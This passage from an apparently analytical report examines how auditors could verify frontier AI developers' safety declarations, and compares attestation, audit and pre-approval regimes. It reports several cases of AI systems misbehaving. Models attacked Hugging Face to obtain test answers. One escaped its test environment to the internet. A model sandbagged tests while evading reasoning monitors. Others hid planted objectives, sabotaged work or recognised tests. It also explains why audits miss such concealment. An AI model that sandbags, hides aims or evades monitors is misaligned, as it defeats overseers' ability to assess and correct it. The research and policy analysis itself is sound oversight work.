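The auditor must still rule out cheating, since a model might have seen the answer during training or found it elsewhere. OpenAI's models apparently attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. But developers have much more to gain from falsely claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability than from falsely claiming that it has one, because under their own frameworks a dangerous ability creates extra work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that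 OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as a result.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the tester asked in the wrong way, or because it underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three normal models with harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

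The auditing team spent up to 160 person-hours studying the five models' answers and internal signals, and classified only one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three normal ones. The team then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models further. It caught the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

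Extra training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training also improved some normal models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

A developer's claim that its model lacks an ability is therefore more credible if the developer first tries to teach the model that ability and reports how far it got, though another teaching method might still work. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to restore in models trained to underperform unless given a password than in models that deliberately underperform without such training. They also say they can't estimate a detection rate from one auditing team and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game.

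The problem also affects models that researchers didn't build to cheat. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, Astra could underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it.

### Claims that safeguards hold

One successful misuse would refute the claim about safeguards in the biological-weapon declaration. An auditor who tries and fails to get past the safeguards has only limited statistical evidence that the claim is true.

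If an auditor makes 3,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and none succeeds, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar attempts would work. If users made 100,000 similar attempts, as many as 100 could still succeed. The calculation doesn't cover tricks that the auditor didn't think of.

In some of OpenAI's tests, a model passes only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts by an attacker, which is much harder than resisting an average attempt. In a related kind of attack, hidden instructions in a web page or file are meant to redirect the model. Astra resisted these attacks 99.79 per cent of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

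The company tested attempts to get harmful help on the model alone, without the extra filters that protect the public version, so the results may make the product look less safe than it is. An auditor checking the developer's declaration would need to test the whole product and retest it whenever the developer changed the model or its filters.

The auditor would also have to judge whether an answer gave "material help". An auditor can check ordinary software that the model wrote by running it, but nobody can responsibly check advice on a biological weapon by following it.

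### The argument that tests can't prove absence

A hidden aim is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it, such as favouring one company whenever it gives advice. If a model has a hidden aim but behaves perfectly in every test, its results are identical to those of a model with no such aim, so no number of these tests can tell the two apart.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws increasingly require evidence that models have no hidden objectives, won't escape control and have only limited dangerous abilities, while auditors mostly have tests of behaviour. They accept that such tests work well for narrower claims, such as whether a model's bias stays within a stated limit. They also concede that research on models' internal workings isn't mature enough to close the gap on its own.

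The argument is sound for a model that never reveals its hidden aim. But most ways of hiding an aim probably fail sometimes. A long run of clean tests is therefore some evidence that there is no hidden aim, because it rules out the less reliable ways of hiding one. The strength of this evidence depends on how well models can hide their aims, which can't be settled by logic alone.

### Access levels and the survey of 21 instruments

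Seth and Sankarapu use five access levels, adapted from earlier work by Casper and colleagues. The last column of the table is a judgement and isn't part of their scheme.

| Access level | What the examiner can see | Claims it helps most with |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers | Abilities that the model has, and safeguards that fail |
| Outside-the-box | Documents about the model and its testing | Whether the company followed a procedure |
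| Grey-box | Some internal signals, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on a secure computer | Signs of a hidden ability or aim |
| White-box | The full weights, the training data and the training process | Abilities that extra training can reveal, and aims that left traces in the training data |
| State-embedded | Whatever a state body can demand by law | Depends on the law |

Seth and Sankarapu rank these levels from lowest to highest, but the best level depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to know whether a company skipped a test would learn more from its emails than from the model's weights.

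They then surveyed 21 laws, codes and policies. For each one, they estimated the access level that its accepted evidence requires (A) and the level that outside evaluators could routinely get under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 (V). The "audit gap" is the difference between V and A. An instrument is green if V is at least as high as A, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if no widely used method could close it. Sixteen instruments were amber. Three were red: SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047 and the EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems.

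However, the colours don't follow from this definition. Eight of the amber instruments accept evidence that requires only behavioural access, which outside evaluators already have, so by the definition they should be green. SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act are both coded as behavioural access plus documents, but SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber.

The reason may be that, in explaining the SB 53 rating, Seth and Sankarapu ask whether behavioural tests and documents could prove that a model poses no catastrophic risk, rather than what evidence the law accepts. That question is reasonable, but if they asked it of every instrument, they would probably rate Article 55 red too.

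Only four of the survey's 21 instruments were checked against the original legal texts. The survey describes SB 53, one of those four, as having no civil penalties, although the law allows up to $1 million per violation. It also mentions four red rows when its table has three, apparently because SB 1047 was counted twice. To its credit, the survey acknowledges that the colours involve judgement and tests how different ratings of the most contestable rows would affect its conclusion. It is still a poor guide to how many laws have a gap or how large the gap is, but the argument about absence doesn't depend on the survey.

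### Searching for a fault that researchers planted

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden aims by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), as the main positive case. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and four teams tried to find out what was wrong with it.

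Three of the four teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. Since it lacked both kinds of access, the result can't show which kind mattered more. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly about its objective didn't work under realistic conditions.

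*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test Anthropic ran of its own audit method in January 2026. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits spent up to two hours on the results. He classified all five models correctly.

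The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when averaging and summarising thousands of conversations. A regulator that received only the summary would have missed that evidence too. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and one even wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the method can catch careless saboteurs, but a careful one might have passed.

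Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded 58 per cent of the time with the best extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts.

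These figures overstate the investigator's ability, because it could make 10 guesses and needed only one to be right. A regulator given the same 10 guesses would have to work out which one was true. The experiment also couldn't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one, because every model had one.

Tools for examining the models' internal workings helped auditors with some models but not others. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confession, but made little difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

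Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower fault by training models to favour one politician, but only in certain conversations. Auditors who could only prompt the models never detected this loyalty until they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no method worked more than 17 per cent of the time. Each result is based on only 30 answers, so a method that never worked in the experiment could still have a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent. Checking samples of the training data worked much better. It found suspicious examples even when they were a small part of the data, though less precisely as the proportion fell.

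The table compares these experiments with the two on sandbagging and sabotaged research.

| Planted fault | Did the researchers try to hide it? | Auditors' result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Yes | Three of four teams found it |
| Sandbagging, 2025 | Yes | One of five models classified correctly, then two of five |
| Sabotage of Anthropic's work, January 2026 | No | All five models classified correctly |
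| Fourteen hidden behaviours, early 2026 | Yes | 35.5% found by chatting, 58% with the best tool |
| Secret loyalty, May 2026 | Yes | 0% found by prompting, or at most 17% when auditors knew the politician |
| Sabotaged research, November 2026 | Yes | 17% of flaws fully identified |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the faults, models and auditors' time differed. Still, the auditors classified every model correctly only when nobody had tried to hide the fault. A dishonest developer's false declaration would be more like the other five rows.

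Researchers planted all these faults, so they knew the correct answers. A real hidden aim might develop by accident during training. It could be easier to find, because nobody designed it to pass an audit, or harder, because no document or employee could reveal it.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. Some AI models can also tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In each of the three families of commercial models, the newest model scored highest.

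*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, centres on the difference between recognising a test when asked and behaving differently because of it. Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can lead a model to behave differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In other experiments, researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering the internal signals associated with being tested.

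Li and colleagues point out that a model might instead behave worse in a test if it recognises that its actions have no real consequences. An auditor who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether its safety score is too high or too low.

The auditor also cannot rely on the model to mention that it is being tested. Li and colleagues treat such remarks as a lower limit on awareness, and Anthropic reported that awareness of tests in its Mythos 5 model was significant but "not always verbalized". Looking inside the model may help, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied.

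Outside evaluators have begun to discount their own results because models can recognise tests. In 2025 Apollo Research couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown little deception partly because it recognised the tests, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Apollo went further with Astra, concluding that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way, Transformer reported. OpenAI noted in Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

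The evaluator METR (2026) raised a similar doubt when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR mostly agreed with the report but thought that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. An audit can still find faults in a model that recognises tests, but if it finds none, the auditor can report only that the model behaved well in tests it may have recognised.

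### What more access would add

The most common proposal is to let auditors see more than they do now. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, for example, METR received a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. That is much more than the public sees, but it is mainly the company's own account.

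Auditors can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise patterns inside a model that accompany deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But the researchers had examples of honest and deceptive answers to work with, which an auditor looking for an unknown aim may not have. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also wrongly flagged normal ones.

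Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial combining three kinds of evidence about a specific claim, such as that a model refuses to help with biological weapons. A probe would predict when the model will refuse, and a second test would disable internal parts of the model to see whether refusals stop. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would check whether the pattern came from that training. They think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones. They also admit a developer could train a model to produce the expected signals without making it safer.

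Training records were the most useful evidence for detecting the secret loyalty. They would be less useful for detecting an aim that arose from ordinary-looking data, and an auditor would also need to know that the developer had handed over all the data.

Interviews with staff can expose a skipped test, but not a weakness that nobody in the company has noticed. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how the company allocates its computing power, which could support what employees report. Even with deep access, Brundage and colleagues don't think auditors can yet reach the highest level of assurance, which would rule out serious deception by the company.

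### Hardware that proves a test took place

An auditor also needs to know that the developer tested the same model that it released. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or change. It works as follows:

1. The auditor loads the test and the developer loads the model, both encrypted, so neither has to show its secrets to the other.
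2. The sealed computer runs the test and calculates a digital fingerprint of the model and of the test. Any change to either would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs a certificate that links the fingerprints to the result, and the computer publishes it in a public log.
4. When people later use the model in a sealed environment, they can check that its fingerprint matches the certificate.

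This would expose a developer that tested one version and released another. It could also stop a developer from training its model on the auditor's questions, because the developer never sees them.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of using a slower processor without the sealed environment. They expect newer graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to about five times.

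The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of the questions in one test correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one, so a certificate for the compressed version is only approximate evidence about the full model. The largest models need many graphics chips at once, and the protected chips that Schnabl and colleagues considered couldn't support that. Everybody must also trust the company that makes the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have found ways to attack such systems.

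A certificate proves only that a particular test of a particular model gave a particular result. If the test used weak prompts, or the model recognised that it was being tested, the sealed computer would still certify the misleading result. A developer could use a certificate to prove that it ran the biological-weapon test in its framework on the model it released, but the auditor would still have to judge whether that test could have exposed weak safeguards.

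## Expert comparisons: attestation, audit or pre-approval for frontier AI

Most experts who have compared ways of enforcing safety declarations accept that today's tests can miss a dangerous ability or a hidden aim. They disagree about what governments should do until the tests improve. Some would let developers declare their own models safe while officials learn how to check. Others would send private auditors into the companies now, or keep a model off the market until an outside party has approved it.

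### Attestation while the state learns to check

In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach, which they call "trust but verify". Their main reason is that developers' disclosures in the first few years should help lawmakers decide which stricter rules are worth having.

Much then depends on details such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Frameworks need detail because officials can check only specific promises. Almost any behaviour satisfies a promise to "assess biological risk", but if the framework names the tests, the passing score and the model version, an official can ask for the results and compare them.

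An obvious objection to California's SB 53 is that no agency routinely checks developers' declarations, so most of the evidence the law generates comes from the companies whose honesty is in question. A careless developer might find few problems and report few incidents, which lawmakers could mistake for a sign of safety.

Ziosi and colleagues concede much of this. They write that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They say SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They also expect many governments to want confidence that a developer has tested a model properly before they allow its release, which is the purpose of pre-approval.

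Experts who would start by trusting developers' own declarations disagree with advocates of stricter regimes largely about timing. Their case gets weaker if the state doesn't use the time to prepare for outside checks. California's credential for independent assessors isn't due until 2028, and auditors won't have to join its register until 2029.

### The administration's case for self-policing

President Trump mainly argues that the United States can't slow down without falling behind China and other countries, and says that "whoever wins SI is going to win", according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. He also thinks the companies understand that they have to police themselves.

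The Trump administration has relied partly on trust, but in June it also issued an order on testing before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the order as a sharp change of direction.

Some evidence supports Trump's side. Days before the companies signed the White House Accord, OpenAI announced that it had halted training and testing of its most advanced models because one of them had escaped its test environment and reached the internet. The company also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements. As far as the public knows, no regulator ordered either step.

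But the public knows about these decisions because OpenAI announced them. Another developer in the same position could have released its model and kept quiet, and outsiders might not have noticed. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) warned about enforcement in its subheading before the White House released the text.

The argument about competition also undermines the argument for trust. If the winner takes everything, a developer could gain far more from a false declaration than the $20 million in the earlier example. Keeping the developer honest would then require a larger sanction or better detection, and the accord has no sanction.

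Defenders of self-policing can argue that other laws punish companies that cause harm or break their word. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI labs should be accountable for any damage their rogue agents do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. The Cato Institute has suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could act against broken safety promises. Both remedies start only after somebody notices the damage or the broken promise, so they work much better for an attack on a company like Hugging Face than for weak safeguards against biological weapons.

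### Independent audit and its four levels

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed case for audits. They want outsiders to verify a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

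They insist that auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the developer. A developer runs many versions at once, including internal ones and ones adapted for particular customers. It may change a filter the week after the audit. It may also protect its public product well but its model weights badly, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters. In the biological-weapon example, an auditor might confirm that the public chatbot refuses every request but never see a customer's version that answers them.

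Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They report "very high uncertainty" about the costs.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
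| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal signals, test logs, decision records and staff from several teams | Sloppy practice, hand-picked results and policies that staff ignore, in the areas the auditor samples | Skilled fraud; problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years; possibly several million dollars a year | Everything, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
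| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | As above, plus the hardware and surprise visits, with several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

AAL-2 would suit half of the biological-weapon declaration fairly well. The auditor would rerun some of the developer's tests, check that staff followed the rules for approving a release, and check that the model it examined was the one on sale. This last check would expose a developer that tested one version and shipped another. The other half of the declaration concerns whether the safeguards hold. Here the auditor would make more attempts to break them and use better tools, but its tests would have the same limits as any others. AAL-2 also includes a search for deliberate underperformance, which auditors have so far struggled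 to detect.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible, but guess that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment started soon. So the audits they recommend for now are good at catching mistakes and carelessness but much worse at catching deliberate deception. Many false declarations may well be careless, though, because executives often sign what a team has told them.

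The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Its auditor can demand records of the kind an AAL-2 auditor sees, but the law doesn't guarantee even the ability to query the model, which is the basis of AAL-1.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to expire when those conditions change. They would check things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, assess each new release when it happens, and use software to monitor for changes in between. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may do.

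### Who pays the auditor, and who checks it

Brundage and colleagues think that keeping auditors independent takes more than a ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in Illinois. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and require a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a developer in either direction. Standard contracts would help too, by stopping developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

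They also want auditors not to depend on any one client. Other professions consider a firm at risk of this when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its yearly fees. Staying below that level would be hard here, since an auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20 per cent of its income from each.

The alternative is to stop the audited company from paying the auditor directly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The money could also come from a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, or the businesses that use AI in sensitive work. Brundage and colleagues find too little evidence to recommend any one of these options, but wanted progress by the end of 2026. For AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the developer. The Gujarat experiment supports the general idea, although it changed the auditors'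 pay and several other things at once.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with standards approved by the government. It would accredit auditors, fine bad ones and withdraw their accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. Because it would be outside the civil service, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

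That wouldn't guarantee good audits. The accounting board's inspectors still find serious gaps in many of the audits they review, though without inspections those gaps would probably go unnoticed.

### What a compliance review does for a company, and what it costs

Compliance reviews are narrower than these audits because they check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues expect the reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees in studies from other fields did better work when they expected an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

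Credible review of one developer also benefits its rivals. Some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define the risk they will accept partly by what competitors have already released. If a reviewer confirms that one company still has its safeguards in place, others have less excuse to drop theirs.

Reviews also have drawbacks. Reviewers see security arrangements that would be useful to a thief, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents beginning with a third party at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews take up managers' and lawyers' time, and some of the expense is the same for small and large companies. Staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation or own shares in the company. A review that proves a company knew about a danger and did nothing could also help somebody sue it for negligence.

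Vague rules can make a review pointless. If a framework says the company "may" consult outside experts, a reviewer can't find a breach whether or not it does. Homewood and colleagues suggest rewriting such clauses as firm commitments that apply when a stated condition is met, and asking reviewers to list any promise too vague to check. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about the meaning of OpenAI's own wording, suggests there could be many such promises.

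No existing kind of firm has all the skills needed. Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds on five criteria, and the four big accounting firms do well on everything except knowledge of AI. Organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know AI best but have no experience of compliance reviews. A team drawn from both is the natural choice. Hiring a well-known firm isn't enough, since PwC, one of the four accounting firms, gave Facebook's privacy programme its favourable opinions.

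A developer could also honestly announce an "independent review" after very different kinds of checks. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues set out, an accounting firm reads documents about how the company intends to govern itself, and the company tells the public only that a review took place. In the most comprehensive version, experts examine technical systems every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays some actions until it complies in key areas.

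### Are there enough auditors?

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questions the idea of a private audit industry. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal with the same title, Khan (2026) argues that the pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as with companies that sell cloud computing to federal agencies. Because there are roughly five frontier developers, Khan thinks officials could do the work faster and more independently than private auditors. Officials would also be closer to the classified information about weapons that some tests need.

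Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research perhaps 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues accept that there are too few people to audit every developer at the highest levels, but think auditors could probably manage broad coverage at the lower ones. They would enlarge the pool by training academics and letting large firms hire specialists as subcontractors. They also don't want to rely on government alone for the necessary skill and speed.

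The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Brundage and colleagues count evaluators while Khan asks for qualified auditors. Someone who is good at probing a model may never have examined a company's records. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which supports Khan on one point: a government can hire such people if it pays for them.

Developers now accept outside scrutiny in principle. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to compliance reviews by May 2025, and the companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has published an initial statement of best practices for assessments, though it is not legally binding. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers can still strongly influence when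 an outsider works, what it examines and what it may publish. Until that changes, an evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose access to the next model.

### Pre-approval and why AI strains it

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out one of the more complete plans for pre-approval, which would cover only the largest AI projects. A developer would need a regulator's permission before a large training run and again before deploying the finished model. Scrutiny would continue after release. The obstacles Salvador lists include developers that deploy without permission, the difficulty of deciding what a model must prove, unreliable experiments, and the burden on companies.

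Requiring approval before training matters more now than it did in 2024. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator that examined models only before public release would have acted too late to prevent the attack.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a version of this regime, which it would itself be subject to. Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified third parties to test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. A government agency could then block a model or pull it from the market, which Amodei compares to aircraft inspection, according to The Decoder.

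The proposal combines an audit by private testers with a veto held by officials. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is worded slightly more loosely. It refers to authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, and an agency that could only deter them wouldn't have a veto.

The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's own employees for part of the checking when it approved the 737 MAX. An AI agency that lacked experts would be tempted to rely on developers' employees in the same way, which makes the comparison with aircraft less reassuring.

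Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell ask whether FDA-style approval suits frontier AI at all. Their paper, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), identifies four areas of poor fit, each involving something that drug regulators can usually take for granted.

A drug keeps the same ingredients after a regulator approves it, but a developer can change an AI model, its filters or the tools it uses at any time. Each change raises the question of whether the earlier approval still holds.

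The drug regulator also has a fair idea of which harms to look for, such as liver damage or death, and trials can measure them. For frontier AI, nobody can list all the ways a model might cause a disaster, let alone put a probability on each. Carpenter and Ezell call this deep uncertainty about harms, as distinct from ordinary risk, where the odds are at least roughly known.

The harm from most drugs is limited to the patients who take them, whereas AI can also harm people who never used the model. If somebody copies the weights, withdrawing approval won't recover the copies.

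Finally, a drug has a maker that the regulator can hold responsible, but with AI, one company may train a model, a second may adapt it, a third may build it into a product, and a user may find a dangerous way to prompt it. Approval of the original model covers only the first of these steps.

These points are reasons not to copy drug regulation, but Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval could never work. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules could remove some of the difficulties. Limiting approval to a handful of very large projects, as Salvador proposes, would also make the product and the responsible company easier to identify.

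Advocates of pre-approval also argue that tests can still prove some models dangerous, and that a veto would be useful in those cases even if approval meant only that the testers had found no danger. The risk is that the public would read "approved" as "safe", and that a developer would cite the approval in court after a disaster.

### A test without a veto

OpenAI proposed a compromise in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's framework. It asked Congress to require developers to submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

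The June executive order gives officials no veto either (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), but OpenAI would make the test compulsory. The company would also require a yearly independent audit like the one in Illinois, and bar federal agencies from using any frontier system that hadn't been through a recognised safety evaluation. That ban is an unusually credible form of exclusion because a developer could end it by taking the test.

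OpenAI says it left out the veto because it prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper" and doesn't want evaluation to discourage developers from releasing models in small steps and learning from each.

Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of the decision is a legitimate aim, and thinks publicity and later liability would be enough for most risks. For the worst risks, she calls relying on them the weakest point in the design, because neither can undo a catastrophe.

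Khan is also concerned about the deadline. If CAISI misses it, whether for lack of staff or any other reason, the developer may release the model without penalty. If CAISI had two teams that each needed six weeks per model, it would finish about 17 evaluations a year. If five developers each released a major version every eight weeks, they would release about 32 a year. Under OpenAI's rule, about 15 models a year would then go on sale before the testers had finished. Under a rule that made developers wait, the queue would grow by about 15 models a year, and companies would press officials to hurry. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, or giving CAISI enough money to keep up.

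Money may not quickly solve the shortage of experts. According to Khan, a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects experts to be scarce, since AI companies also want to hire them. At the prices Brundage and colleagues give, AAL-2 audits of five developers would cost only about $5 million.

OpenAI's plan would also override state laws on the same risks once the federal system was in place. Khan worries that Congress might override them first, leaving a period with no working rules. Congress can cancel SB 53 in a sentence, but it will take years to build reliable tests, define "severe risk" and train assessors. She points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident.

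OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this. It would build up CAISI's staff and expertise before making evaluations compulsory, and it presents the override as a companion to a "comprehensive federal framework". Khan worries that Congress might not follow that sequence. OpenAI later called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", which goes further than the accord it signed.

If CAISI published a finding that a model's biological-weapon safeguards were weak and the developer released the model anyway, the developer could hardly claim later that it had believed its safety declaration in good faith. The finding would help enforcement only if Congress keeps a ban on false declarations, and CAISI would have to find the weakness first.

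### RAND's four models and what other industries learned

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, looked at how other industries enforce security rules. Their report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, describes four ways to do the same for AI developers. These approaches address security, such as preventing the theft of model weights, but not everything a safety declaration might cover.

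| RAND's model | Closest regime | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces, with approval of security plans and inspections | Pre-approval, then audit | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Pre-approval for one customer | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification that the industry runs | Voluntary audit | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
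| Self-regulation with government help | Attestation, or less | Low | Low | Low |

The options that provide more security also cost the industry more. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one over the others. They think a government that expects catastrophic harm from AI has reason to choose a strict option, and one that expects milder harm has reason to choose a lenient one.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, informed by real cases. American electricity companies once had voluntary reliability standards, and some didn't follow them. In 2005, after a series of blackouts, Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise companies. In health care, the government at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of how well they protected patient records, and found widespread non-compliance when it began to audit a sample. Checks on defence contractors' own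 statements about their cybersecurity also found non-compliance.

Stricter systems failed too, usually because they ran short of people or used poor tests. Federal approval of cloud computing services became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services. The health department lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. Some of the scanning tools used to certify payment card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates. Officials went more than a decade without updating the cybersecurity guidance for dangerous chemical plants.

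The cloud example is perhaps the most worrying for AI, because if approval took too long, customers might turn to models that had never been through it, including foreign ones.

These cases support the claim that self-assessment alone isn't enough. They are less useful for choosing among the stricter models, because little public information exists about how secure the companies in each system were. Mitch and colleagues say they couldn't determine which approach gives the best security. They also interviewed only 17 people about AI, few of whom worked at an AI lab.

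### The facts in dispute

These experts disagree partly about values, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. They also disagree on four factual questions, where better evidence could narrow their differences.

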